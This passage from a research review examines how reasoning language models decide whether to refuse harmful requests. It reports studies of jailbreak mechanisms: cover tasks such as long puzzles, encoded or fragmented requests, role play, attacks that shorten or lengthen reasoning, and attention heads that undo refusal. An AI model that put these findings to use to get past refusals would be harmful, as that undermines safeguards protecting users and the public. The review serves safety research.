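Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, separated the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty of its presentation by changing only how the prompt presented each problem. They averaged the accuracy of five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to do a second task alongside the main one.

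| Main task | No second task | Remembering three words | Counting keywords | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Completing analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Remembering words, the task most like a load on human working memory, had no measurable effect on mathematics. Counting did more damage, so the effect seems to depend on what the second task makes the model do. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of several problems together, accuracy in mathematics fell much further, by 34 percentage points, although the prompt's information and length were unchanged.

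Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to estimate load from 30 features of a model's activations, such as their strength and spread. The resulting Extraneous Load Score distinguished easy from hard presentations of new problems well, and it barely changed when the problems themselves became harder. On difficult analogies, accuracy dropped by 57 percentage points, while the score changed by about 6% of its usual gap between easy and hard presentations.

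This result does not fit a single pool of memory, because hard problems should drain such a pool just as messy prompts do. The classifier also often failed on kinds of load that were absent from its training data, so the researchers concluded that no single internal direction represents load. The classifier needed a few examples of each new kind to recognise it reliably.

These experiments measure accuracy under a second task, the number of irrelevant tokens, and patterns in activations. None measures a store with a known capacity, so "working memory" remains an analogy when applied to language models. Attention is the closest thing these models have to a fixed budget. If overload means a shortage of attention for the harmful words, it is a form of refusal dilution and needs no separate theory. The drops in accuracy are real, but Gupta and colleagues did not study refusal, so their results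 neither confirm nor refute the claim that load weakens it.

### Telling the accounts apart

Refusal dilution predicts that longer text weakens refusal, whatever the text asks the model to do. The evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal they measured fell as reasoning grew longer, but when Lee and colleagues added irrelevant text, refusal rates rose more often than they fell.

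The competing-objectives explanation predicts that a strong task will suppress refusal even in a short prompt, and the evidence for this is better. Reversing the rules about apologies changed GPT-4's behaviour without much changing the prompt's length. An instruction to answer with one letter takes only a sentence, and the signs of refusal returned when the heads that carried it out were suppressed. The role plays used by Chowdhury and colleagues were also short, but were not compared with neutral text of equal length.

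If models comply because they fail to recognise the harm, their activations should show no sign of it. In role play, however, activations still showed strong signs of harm at the request. The prediction fits some disguises better. Chua and colleagues found little sign of harm at the end of prompts that rewrote requests as code, and Kwon reports that encoding a request degrades the signal that a probe reads. Mismatched generalisation may therefore explain compliance with these disguised requests better than a conflict between goals does.

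Recognition and competition can also jointly affect whether a model refuses. A model that clearly recognises a request as harmful may refuse it when the pull to comply is weak but answer it when the pull is strong. When Kwon weakened the agreeable opening until the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, the strength of the harm signal partly predicted which ones it refused. In comparisons of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher signal 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. Under the full-strength opening, the model answered almost every request, however strong the signal.

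Unlike the other explanations, cognitive overload predicts that harder work should weaken refusal even when the prompt's length, disguise and task stay the same. None of these studies tested that. Shuffling a problem makes it much harder without adding a word, so a researcher could attach the same plainly worded forbidden request to ordered and shuffled versions and compare the refusal rates. A lower rate for the shuffled version would support overload, while equal rates would count against it.

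## When a reasoning model decides whether to refuse

Refusal dilution and cognitive overload both suppose that working on the cover task weakens refusal while the model reasons. That is possible only if the model hasn't settled whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. If the shop's assistant has settled on describing pizza by the time it finishes reading the message, a page of arithmetic in its chain of thought can't affect the outcome, and the cover task must have had its effect while the assistant was reading.

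Researchers can't observe a model's decision directly, but they can rerun the model from some point in its reasoning and see whether the outcome varies. They can also train a probe to predict the outcome from the activations at that point, or track the strength of a refusal signal from one token to the next. These methods measure different things. Even if a probe predicts the outcome correctly nine times out of ten at the first token, the outcome isn't necessarily fixed there, and rerunning the model from that token could still produce a different one.

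### Five chains of thought, five answers each

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 prompts from five public benchmarks, some plainly harmful and some borderline. They added 500 borderline prompts for this test because some models refused so much of the original set. They reran each model to get five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, for a total of 25 answers per prompt. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

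Three of the four models were distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety rules. GPT-OSS-20B also served as the judge.

The test compares two standard deviations. One covers all the scores for a prompt, and the other covers only the scores that follow a single chain of thought. Suppose the shop's assistant writes five chains of thought about the pizza question. After two of them it refuses all five times, and after the other three it describes pizza all five times. The 25 scores are ten 0s and fifteen 1s, so their standard deviation is

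√(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49

Within each chain the scores are identical, so the standard deviation is 0 and the outcome depends entirely on which chain the assistant wrote. If every chain had led to two refusals and three descriptions, the standard deviation would be 0.49 both within each chain and across all responses, and the choice of chain would explain none of the variation.

The table gives the averages over all prompts.

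| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers after one chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain removed about half of the spread for the two DeepSeek models and nearly all of it for GPT-OSS-20B. Some of this drop would occur even if the chains made no difference, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25. But every model had prompts on which some chains reliably led to refusal and others to compliance, which chance explains poorly. On those prompts, the decision had not been made when the reasoning began.

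Values in the first column can reach about 0.5 for yes-or-no outcomes. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.045, so on most prompts it did the same thing every time. It may have decided before it started to reason, or all its chains of reasoning may have reached the same decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that this test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The first sentence of the reasoning

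To find out where in the reasoning chain the outcome becomes fixed, the researchers took 32 prompts per model for which different chains led to opposite outcomes. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome often stopped varying after the first sentence. With GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank gradually along the chain.

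They then wrote opening sentences and had the distilled Llama model continue from each one 15 times. For one request about fraud, the average score was 0.00 when the opening presented the request as something another person had asked, and 0.98 when it treated the question as the model's own. In the shop, the corresponding openings would be "someone is asking me what pizza is like" and "I'm trying to work out what pizza is like". Requests about misinformation, harassment and violence showed similar contrasts, although some openings of the second kind had mixed results.

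The same sentences had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models learned from text generated by DeepSeek-R1 and may have picked up the same associations from it.

Because the researchers chose the sentences, the different outcomes are an effect of the wording, not just a sign of what the model would have done anyway. This suggests one way a cover task might work. An instruction to solve a puzzle may lead the model to begin by working on the puzzle as a separate task, rather than by noting that the user wants something forbidden. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not use cover tasks.

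It is also unclear how many models behave like this. Distillation may teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation but has little effect on its decision, which would explain the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-OSS-20B is also the larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. Researchers often use small distilled models to study the safety of reasoning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that such findings may not transfer to models trained differently.

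### Refusal in the activations and in the text

If the chain of thought helps decide whether a model refuses, interfering with the activations alone should disable refusal less reliably. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from all four models and tested them on 24 prompts that every model had refused. The average score rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and on whether the direction came from the end of the prompt or from the reasoning.

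Compliance therefore increased, but less reliably than after the same operation on ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' scores on reasoning benchmarks also typically fell by 5% to 30%, whereas chat models had lost very little. The effect seems to depend on the model, since Zhao and colleagues had more success with Qwen3-14B.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the effect of the chain of thought's text on refusal from that of the model's activations. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused and shifted the model's activations away from refusal. The model then complied with 39% of the requests when its original chain of thought was kept and 70% when there was no chain, so the original reasoning had been supporting the refusals. When the model wrote a new chain under the shifted activations, it complied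 with 94%.

The researchers then removed the shift to the model's activations and kept only the new chain of thought. Compliance was 48%. The reasoning text therefore carries part of the decision, and the model rereads that text as it writes the answer. These results come from one small distilled model.

### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give reasoning a smaller role. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, based on its activations at the first token of the chain of thought, before it had written anything of substance. The models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

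The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random prompt that the model went on to refuse than to a random prompt that it answered, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probes had to label each prompt as refused or answered, their accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was between 76% and 88%.

Probes at earlier points in the prompt predicted refusal poorly, and their performance rose sharply just before the reasoning began. The model's first word had almost no predictive value, but a probe can easily beat that control. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that two distilled DeepSeek models nearly always open with a word such as "Okay", even when they end up refusing. A classifier that read the whole prompt would be a harder comparison, because a probe can score well by recognising the kinds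 of prompt that a model usually refuses.

Ri and colleagues next asked whether the outcome can still change later. They sampled eight chains of thought per prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If *q* is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of variation is

4*q*(1 − *q*)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning, which is what one would get if about one answer in 20 went the other way. It fell further with longer portions.

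Outcomes therefore rarely vary once a fifth of the reasoning is in place. The first fifth, including the first sentence, could still affect the outcome. The measure compares answers from the same cutoff point with one another, so eight answers can agree after a fifth of the reasoning and still differ from the answer the full chain would have produced.

Another test compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it never improved a model's handling of both kinds of prompt. With reasoning on, three models refused fewer harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

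### Hesitation that changes nothing

A chain of thought can look undecided even when the outcome is settled. The shop's assistant might write that it should not discuss pizza, then that the customer probably means well, then that it must follow the rules, and still describe pizza.

Ri and colleagues looked for swings between refusal and compliance in the reasoning on 500 prompts. Three other models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning chains contained at least one swing. To test whether a swing affected the final answer, the researchers sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after.

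About three-quarters of the swings came when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always moved the outcome in the direction of the text, so these models do deliberate, but not often.

Someone who reads a model's reasoning can easily be misled about whether its final answer will be safe. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compared how well graduate students, GPT-4.1 and a simple probe on the model's activations could predict this from a chain of thought. The probe did best. After 20 sentences of reasoning, it could predict the safety of answers that came up to 50 sentences later.

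A similar pattern appears outside safety. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often detect a model's decision to use a software tool before the model started reasoning. When they reversed the decision by altering activations, the model often gave reasons for the new choice in its chain of thought.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found an apparent decision at the opposite end of the reasoning. They trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary chat replies, then used it to score every token of the prompt and the chain of thought for refusal.

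In distilled DeepSeek models and other models that often complied with harmful requests, the score climbed and then stayed high for much of the reasoning, at a level comparable to that of much safer models. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, where the model writes a fixed marker to close its reasoning and begin the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and the reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

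The closing marker is the same whether a request is harmful or harmless, so it cannot cause the drop by itself. Yin and colleagues suspected that some attention heads bring in information from earlier text that pushes against refusal. They fed each head's output to the probe separately and found that a small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, lowered the score. Switching off about 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

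That intervention is good evidence that these heads help cause compliance. It is less clear what the plateau represents. The probe was trained to distinguish refused harmful requests from ordinary conversation, and these differ in subject as well as in outcome. A high score in the middle of the reasoning could therefore mean that the model is heading towards a refusal, or only that it is processing harmful content. In the second case, the models recognised the harm throughout and complied anyway, rather than giving up an intention to refuse.

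A small study of medical language models suggests that recognising an unsafe request is separate from refusing it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined 20 unsafe clinical requests, 14 of which the models refused and six of which they answered. Signs of safety concern appeared in both groups. Signs of refusal were mostly absent while the models read the requests. They formed only during text generation, and never formed in the six answered cases.

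### How far the findings agree

All three groups studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and their results for it look contradictory at first. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the model's first sentence often determines whether it refuses, while Yin and colleagues found a strong refusal signal that lasts until the end. In a supplementary analysis, Ri and colleagues measured how far apart the model's activations for refused and answered prompts are. The separation was large at the first token, small in the middle and large again at the end.

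Much of the contradiction goes away if we distinguish a signal's strength from how well it separates refusals from answers. Suppose the assistant registers "forbidden subject" every time a customer asks about pizza. The signal is then equally strong during the reasoning whether the assistant goes on to refuse or answer. If it drops at the end only when the assistant goes on to answer, it separates the two outcomes only there. A high plateau and a low separation in the middle could therefore describe the same process, and the state at the first token might indicate which prompts will later show the drop. None of the three research groups tested this connection.

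The results for GPT-OSS-20B are also more compatible than they seem. Yamaguchi and colleagues found gradual decisions on prompts they had picked because different reasoning chains led to opposite outcomes. A probe that reads the model's state before the reasoning makes only one prediction per prompt, so Ri and colleagues' probe has to get these cases wrong about half the time. Ri and colleagues' averages cover all prompts, including the many that a model treats the same way on every attempt, so reasoning can matter a great deal for a minority of requests and still have very little effect overall.

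Findings about the start of the reasoning are harder to reconcile. Yang, Yu and colleagues compared three distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families. The two kinds of model had partly aligned refusal signals while reading a harmful request, but the reasoning models' signal dropped sharply at the first generated token. Forcing the reasoning to begin with one safety-related word cut the attack success rate on openly harmful requests from 37% to 4% for the distilled Llama model and from 49% to 20% for the Qwen one.

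This fits the finding about opening sentences well but is harder to reconcile with a signal that stays strong until the closing marker. The signal might drop at the first token and recover as the model discusses the request, but Yang, Yu and colleagues averaged over all layers and Yin and colleagues used only the last layer, so their curves are not directly comparable.

Studies agree more firmly on how reasoning affects these weaker models. When Yin and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, the cliff became smaller and the models refused more often. Three of the four models Ri and colleagues tested also complied with harmful requests more often when reasoning was on. Neither change would affect a decision that was completely fixed before the reasoning.

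### Timing under a cover task

Yamaguchi and colleagues used openly worded prompts, and Yin and colleagues used a mix of open and disguised ones. Ri and colleagues write that their work does not directly study jailbreak attacks, but 2,000 of their 2,500 harmful prompts come from a collection of jailbreak-style requests, and the other 500 are adversarial prompts written by experts. Their results therefore apply to disguised requests more than that remark suggests. But they average over many disguises, and when the model decides probably depends on the disguise.

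A model deciding whether to refuse an encoded request may not be able to identify what is being requested until it has decoded the text. Before the reasoning starts, the shop's assistant can recognize that a message contains a letter puzzle, and perhaps that puzzles are suspicious, but it may not yet have worked out the word "pizza". The same applies to an aim that the model has to infer from scattered clues.

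Research on ordinary questions supports the idea that models settle on an answer later when the task is harder. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models usually commit to an answer in one sharp step, well before their reasoning ends. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the timing depends on difficulty. In DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, a probe could detect the answer to easy recall questions almost from the start, but the answer to hard, multi-step questions became detectable only gradually. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, with similar accuracy. If a model decides early whether to refuse a plainly worded request, that is therefore weak evidence that it decides early on a request it must first work out.

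Role play leaves the request readable from the beginning, so the role play can take effect before any reasoning. Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements suggest this, since the signs of harm had faded before the reply began. Yang, Yu and colleagues found a related limit when they trained a special first token to maintain the refusal signal. In the distilled Llama model, the token reduced compliance with openly harmful requests from 37% to 2%, but compliance with jailbreak-style requests only from 51% to 23%. They suggest that jailbreaks often act earlier, on the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful.

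The timing matters most for long puzzles, because refusal dilution requires the reasoning itself to weaken the refusal. A finding that outcomes settle in the first fifth of the reasoning does not rule this out. In a 47,000-token chain, such as the one Zhao and colleagues used, the first fifth is more than 9,000 tokens long and may consist entirely of puzzle-solving.

Refusal weakens before the answer in both the cliff and dilution, but dilution implies a gradual decline as harmless text accumulates. Yin and colleagues instead found a plateau followed by a sudden drop, with particular attention heads working against refusal. Their plateau does not refute dilution, because a model reasoning about an openly harmful request keeps returning to the harmful subject, so its context never fills with the harmless text that dilution requires.

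## Whether more reasoning protects or endangers

If a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses, changing the amount of reasoning should change how often it refuses. Several research groups have tested this, with conflicting results. In some experiments, more reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero, but in another it was associated with three times as much compliance.

The groups varied the amount of reasoning in different ways. An effort setting makes the model reason more or less, but the model still chooses where to stop. A token limit cuts the reasoning off at a fixed length and makes the model answer. Asking for long, step-by-step reasoning in the prompt adds an instruction to the request. The shop's assistant might treat the pizza question differently depending on whether the shop raised the effort setting, a token limit cut off the reasoning, or the customer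 asked for twenty steps of working.

### OpenAI's tests on o1

The best-known evidence that more reasoning protects models comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning effort they requested from two 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks.

One test combined each of 60 harmful requests with 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers. The score for each request was the average for the worst 10% of responses, about three or four of the 35, so a model could not do well just by resisting most of the jailbreaks. The scores improved almost steadily as the models reasoned more.

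Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and almost 23 at the highest. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, and success rates hardly differed among the top three levels.

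More reasoning helped most on tasks where failure was unambiguous. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text in which an attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. For any fixed attack strength, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. But when the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, the success rate rose before it fell. With very little reasoning, o1-mini apparently could not follow the attacker's pattern, much as a model that cannot read a cipher is safe from requests written in it.

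More reasoning did not help against an automated attacker that had up to 25 attempts to reword each harmful request. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent, which left a question that the rules allowed the model to answer, so longer reasoning would not produce a refusal. The grader then compared the answer with the original request.

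### Attacks on the length of the reasoning

An attacker can try to weaken the protection that reasoning gives a model by making it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues tested this by combining a prompt designed to shorten reasoning with a long series of examples. The attack considerably shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made attacks on it more successful, but had less effect on o1-preview. A service can watch for this attack because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

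The opposite strategy, "nerd sniping", draws the model into long and useless reasoning. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Higher effort still makes the models safer on average. Both can be true, just as students who get more time for an exam tend to do better, yet often get wrong the questions they spend longest on.

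The result does not show that long reasoning caused the failures, since a confusing prompt could cause both. But the automated attacker did sometimes find prompts that kept the model working on unrelated tasks, nine months before Zhao and colleagues published their attack using long puzzles.

### More effort when the model must infer the aim

Fu and colleagues tested GPT-oss-120b at different reasoning effort settings on requests whose aim the model had to piece together from fragments. The table gives the share of safe responses, averaged over the three kinds of fragmented request.

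| Reasoning effort | No filler | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

Without filler, extra reasoning stopped improving safety beyond medium effort. In the long texts it kept helping, but more than a third of the responses were still unsafe at high effort. Requests that called for deduction had the lowest share of safe responses at low effort and gained more from extra reasoning than simpler requests did. Fu and colleagues suggest that working out a request's aim and judging it may compete for a limited amount of reasoning.

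To find the cause of the improvement, they examined the reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b on 900 fragmented requests in texts of 16,000 tokens. At low effort, the model wrote 311 characters on average, and 7% of its responses were safe. In 73% of cases, it combined the fragments without recognising that the result was harmful. At high effort, it wrote 3,884 characters, 76% of its responses were safe, and this kind of failure fell to 13%. Cases in which the model noticed the danger and complied anyway fell from 20% to 10%.

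More reasoning therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving the model a chance to identify harm in what it had worked out. The analysis classifies what the model wrote, so it cannot prove that identifying the harm caused the refusals. Even the high setting produced well under a thousand words of reasoning, so the benefit may not extend to reasoning as long as the puzzle reasoning that Zhao and colleagues studied in Qwen3-14B, which ran to 47,000 tokens.

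### Longer reasoning and more compliance

Zhao and colleagues began their work on long puzzles with a pilot study of s1-32B, an open reasoning model. They gave it 100 harmful requests from HarmBench under three conditions. The model complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% with its usual reasoning, and 80% with a prompt that encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning.

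The three conditions differ in more than the length of the reasoning, so their figures are not points on one scale. The placeholder removes nearly all of the model's own thinking, while the last condition adds an instruction. As competing objectives would predict, telling a model to work through a forbidden request step by step may push it to carry out the request, however many tokens it then writes. A fairer comparison would include a prompt that asks for equally long reasoning about whether to answer.

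In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the reasoning tokens without changing the prompt. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on openly harmful requests from StrongREJECT and disguised ones from WildJailbreak. The table gives the attack success rates with normal reasoning and with no reasoning.

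| Model | StrongREJECT, reasoning on | StrongREJECT, off | WildJailbreak, reasoning on | WildJailbreak, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 3% | 80% | 25% |
| 8 billion parameters | 32% | 4% | 71% | 27% |
| 14 billion parameters | 54% | 1% | 67% | 15% |

The exact rates depend on the judge. With a different judge, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate on StrongREJECT was 53% instead of 32%. But the differences between reasoning and no reasoning are mostly larger than this 21-point gap.

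Between these extremes, the researchers reduced the limit from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten. On the open requests, the success rate fell fairly steadily as the limit tightened. On the disguised requests, it stayed high from 1,024 tokens to 32 and dropped only when almost no reasoning was left.

The second pattern fits poorly with refusal dilution, which predicts that refusal weakens gradually as text accumulates. If 32 tokens of reasoning do nearly as much damage as a thousand, most of the damage must happen in the first sentence or two. That agrees better with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the opening sentence could determine whether two distilled DeepSeek models refused. It also means that a service could not protect these models from disguised requests just by shortening their reasoning. Switching reasoning off does protect them, but it makes them much worse at the work people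 use them for. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50% to 19%.

### Experiments with no clear trend

Zhao and colleagues also ran their long-puzzle attack on GPT-5-mini at three effort settings. The attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. Each figure covers only 50 requests, so the gap between the highest and lowest is four requests, and the test could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

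The effort setting may also have changed the reasoning less than its name suggests. Zhao and colleagues note that OpenAI does not specify how much the setting determines the length of the chain of thought. Their attack also revises its prompts to make the target reason for longer, which counteracts a low setting. Still, the attack succeeded about two-thirds of the time at high effort, so high effort was not a reliable defence.

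Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, covering a dozen open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a budget of between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. When a model reached its budget, they inserted text that ended the reasoning and prompted the final answer. When a model was about to stop early, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue.

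The reasoning budget made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection covering 45 categories. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget. More reasoning did help models resist prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions that the model should ignore. QwQ-32B ignored them about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. More reasoning also helped it keep a secret, raising its success rate from about 60% to 80%.

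In both of those tasks, the prompt stated exactly what the model must not do. Wu and colleagues think that longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to identify and apply that rule. Harmful requests are more ambiguous, and the model has to rely on its training to determine what is not allowed. OpenAI's tests on o1 showed a similar contrast between clear and ambiguous tasks.

The smallest budget was 100 tokens, so this experiment would have missed any harm done by the first few sentences of reasoning. It counts against the idea that length alone weakens refusal, because extending the reasoning to 16,000 tokens did not make the models noticeably more compliant. But inserting "Wait" may itself lead a model to reconsider. The models also used those tokens to think about a harmful request, whereas a long puzzle fills the reasoning with something else.

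### When the reasoning itself counts as a failure

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the chain of thought instead of the answer. On harmful requests, the share of safe results fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning budget grew. On prompt injection, the share for one distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters fell from about 90% to below 20%.

They explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose every token has at least some small probability *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it. The probability that a chain of *L* tokens contains at least one harmful token is then at least

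1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If *p* is one in ten thousand, the chance that a chain contains something harmful is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The chance rises simply because the chain is longer, which does not mean the model has become more willing to help. Once a chain has settled on refusing, further tokens may add hardly any risk.

How much this matters depends on who can read the reasoning. An attacker who sees a harmful explanation in the chain of thought has what they wanted, even if the model refuses in its final answer. DeepSeek and Qwen models show their full reasoning, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that hidden reasoning can still cause harm if the model uses software tools while it thinks, or if an attacker extracts the text.

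Comparisons between models also depend on whether the reasoning is judged or only the answer. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, counted a response as unsafe if either was harmful. For four models that can reason or answer directly, the average attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 16.3% with reasoning and 9.3% without. Counting only the answers lowers the first figure to 10.8%, so most of the increase came from harmful reasoning text. The effect on answers varied by model, with reasoning raising Qwen3-32B's rate from 7% to 13% and lowering GLM-4.5-Air's from 15% to 9%.

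### Reasoning models compared with other models

Li and colleagues tested 32 open models. The three safest, GPT-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-oss-120b, were all reasoning models, but so were the distilled DeepSeek models, which were among the least safe. The ranking cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differed in their safety data and training methods.

Results were also mixed for models that can switch reasoning on and off, which offer a better comparison. Across 56 kinds of jailbreak, reasoning helped the GPT-oss models, GLM-4.5-Air and Seed-OSS-36B, but made several Qwen3 models and a Huawei model more vulnerable. It helped more consistently when the attacker had written the start of the model's reply, apparently because a model that reasons can reconsider that opening. Against the strongest version of this attack, GPT-oss-120b gave unsafe responses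 to 35% of AdvBench requests in its fast mode and to none in its slower one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found that reasoning made Qwen3-8B much less safe under attack. Under six common jailbreaks, mostly role plays and instructions that discourage refusal, 76% of its responses were safe with reasoning off and 52% with it on. Reasoning made little difference without a jailbreak, with 99% of responses safe when it was off and 97% when it was on.

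Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning gives the attacker another chance to get the model to comply. Their experiment cannot test this, because it compared two modes and did not vary the length of the reasoning within either. Developers train the two modes on different material, and a model may have been trained less on refusing in one of them.

### Why the results differ

The table sets side by side the experiments that changed the amount of reasoning on harmful requests.

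| Model | What changed | Requests | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | Effort | Known jailbreaks | Safer |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | Effort | Rewording by an automated attacker | No clear change |
| GPT-oss-120b | Effort | Aims to be inferred | Safer |
| GPT-5-mini | Effort | Long puzzles | No clear change |
| A dozen open models | Token budget, 100 to 16,000 | Plain requests | No clear change |
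| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models | Token limit, 1,024 down to none | Plain and disguised requests | Less safe |
| s1-32B | Placeholder, or a prompt asking for more | Plain requests | Less safe |

Training probably explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI taught o1 and the GPT-oss models to recall and apply safety rules while they reason, so more reasoning gives them more opportunity to do so. The distilled DeepSeek models learned to reason by imitating another model's text. Ri and colleagues found the same division. With reasoning switched on, GPT-oss-20b refused more harmful requests, while the other three models they tested refused fewer. No experiment gave the same model both kinds of training, so this explanation remains an inference from comparing different companies' models.

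The effect may also depend on how an experiment changes the amount of reasoning, because every experiment in the table in which more reasoning made models safer used an effort setting. But those experiments also tested only OpenAI's models, so it is hard to tell whether the result comes from the effort setting or from how the models were trained.

Neither explanation accounts for GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that showed no clear benefit from more reasoning effort on long puzzles. What the model reasons about may matter here. Fu and colleagues' fragments made the model think about the harmful aim because it had to work that aim out. With a number puzzle, a model can spend any amount of effort without getting closer to considering whether it should answer.

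### A signal divided by k + 1

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express this idea mathematically. They propose that a model's safety depends on how much of its reasoning deals with safety, and that a more complex disguise requires more of this safety reasoning.

Their theory represents a prompt as the average of several concepts. One of them, *c*₀, is the harmful aim, and the others, *c*₁ to *c*_k, are harmless wrapping:

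*x*₀ = (*c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*_k) / (*k* + 1)

Each concept is a vector of length one, and all of them are at right angles to each other, so a measurement of one picks up nothing from the rest. The model's safety detector is another vector, *w*. It responds to the harmful concept with strength *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, and does not respond to the harmless ones at all. Its response to the whole prompt is therefore

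⟨*w*, *x*₀⟩ = (*δ* + 0 + … + 0) / (*k* + 1) = *δ* / (*k* + 1)

Suppose the detector responds to a plain question about pizza with a strength of 0.5. If the customer adds four harmless concepts, the response is averaged over five concepts and falls to 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. Tian and Tandon's model of a filter uses the same kind of average. In both, the content of the prompt weakens the signal before any reasoning begins.

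The theory then assumes that the model refuses only if the signal reaches *δ*, its level for the plain request, and asks how much safety reasoning would restore it. Suppose the model writes *t* steps that each name the harmful concept and judge that it should refuse. The proof treats these steps as training examples, and it treats attention as a single round of learning from them. It takes this idea from earlier theoretical work on simplified attention layers. The detector becomes

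*w′* = *w* + *η* *t* (1 − *δ*) *c*₀

where *η* is the strength of the learning. The new response to the prompt is

⟨*w′*, *x*₀⟩ = (*δ* + *η* *t* (1 − *δ*)) / (*k* + 1)

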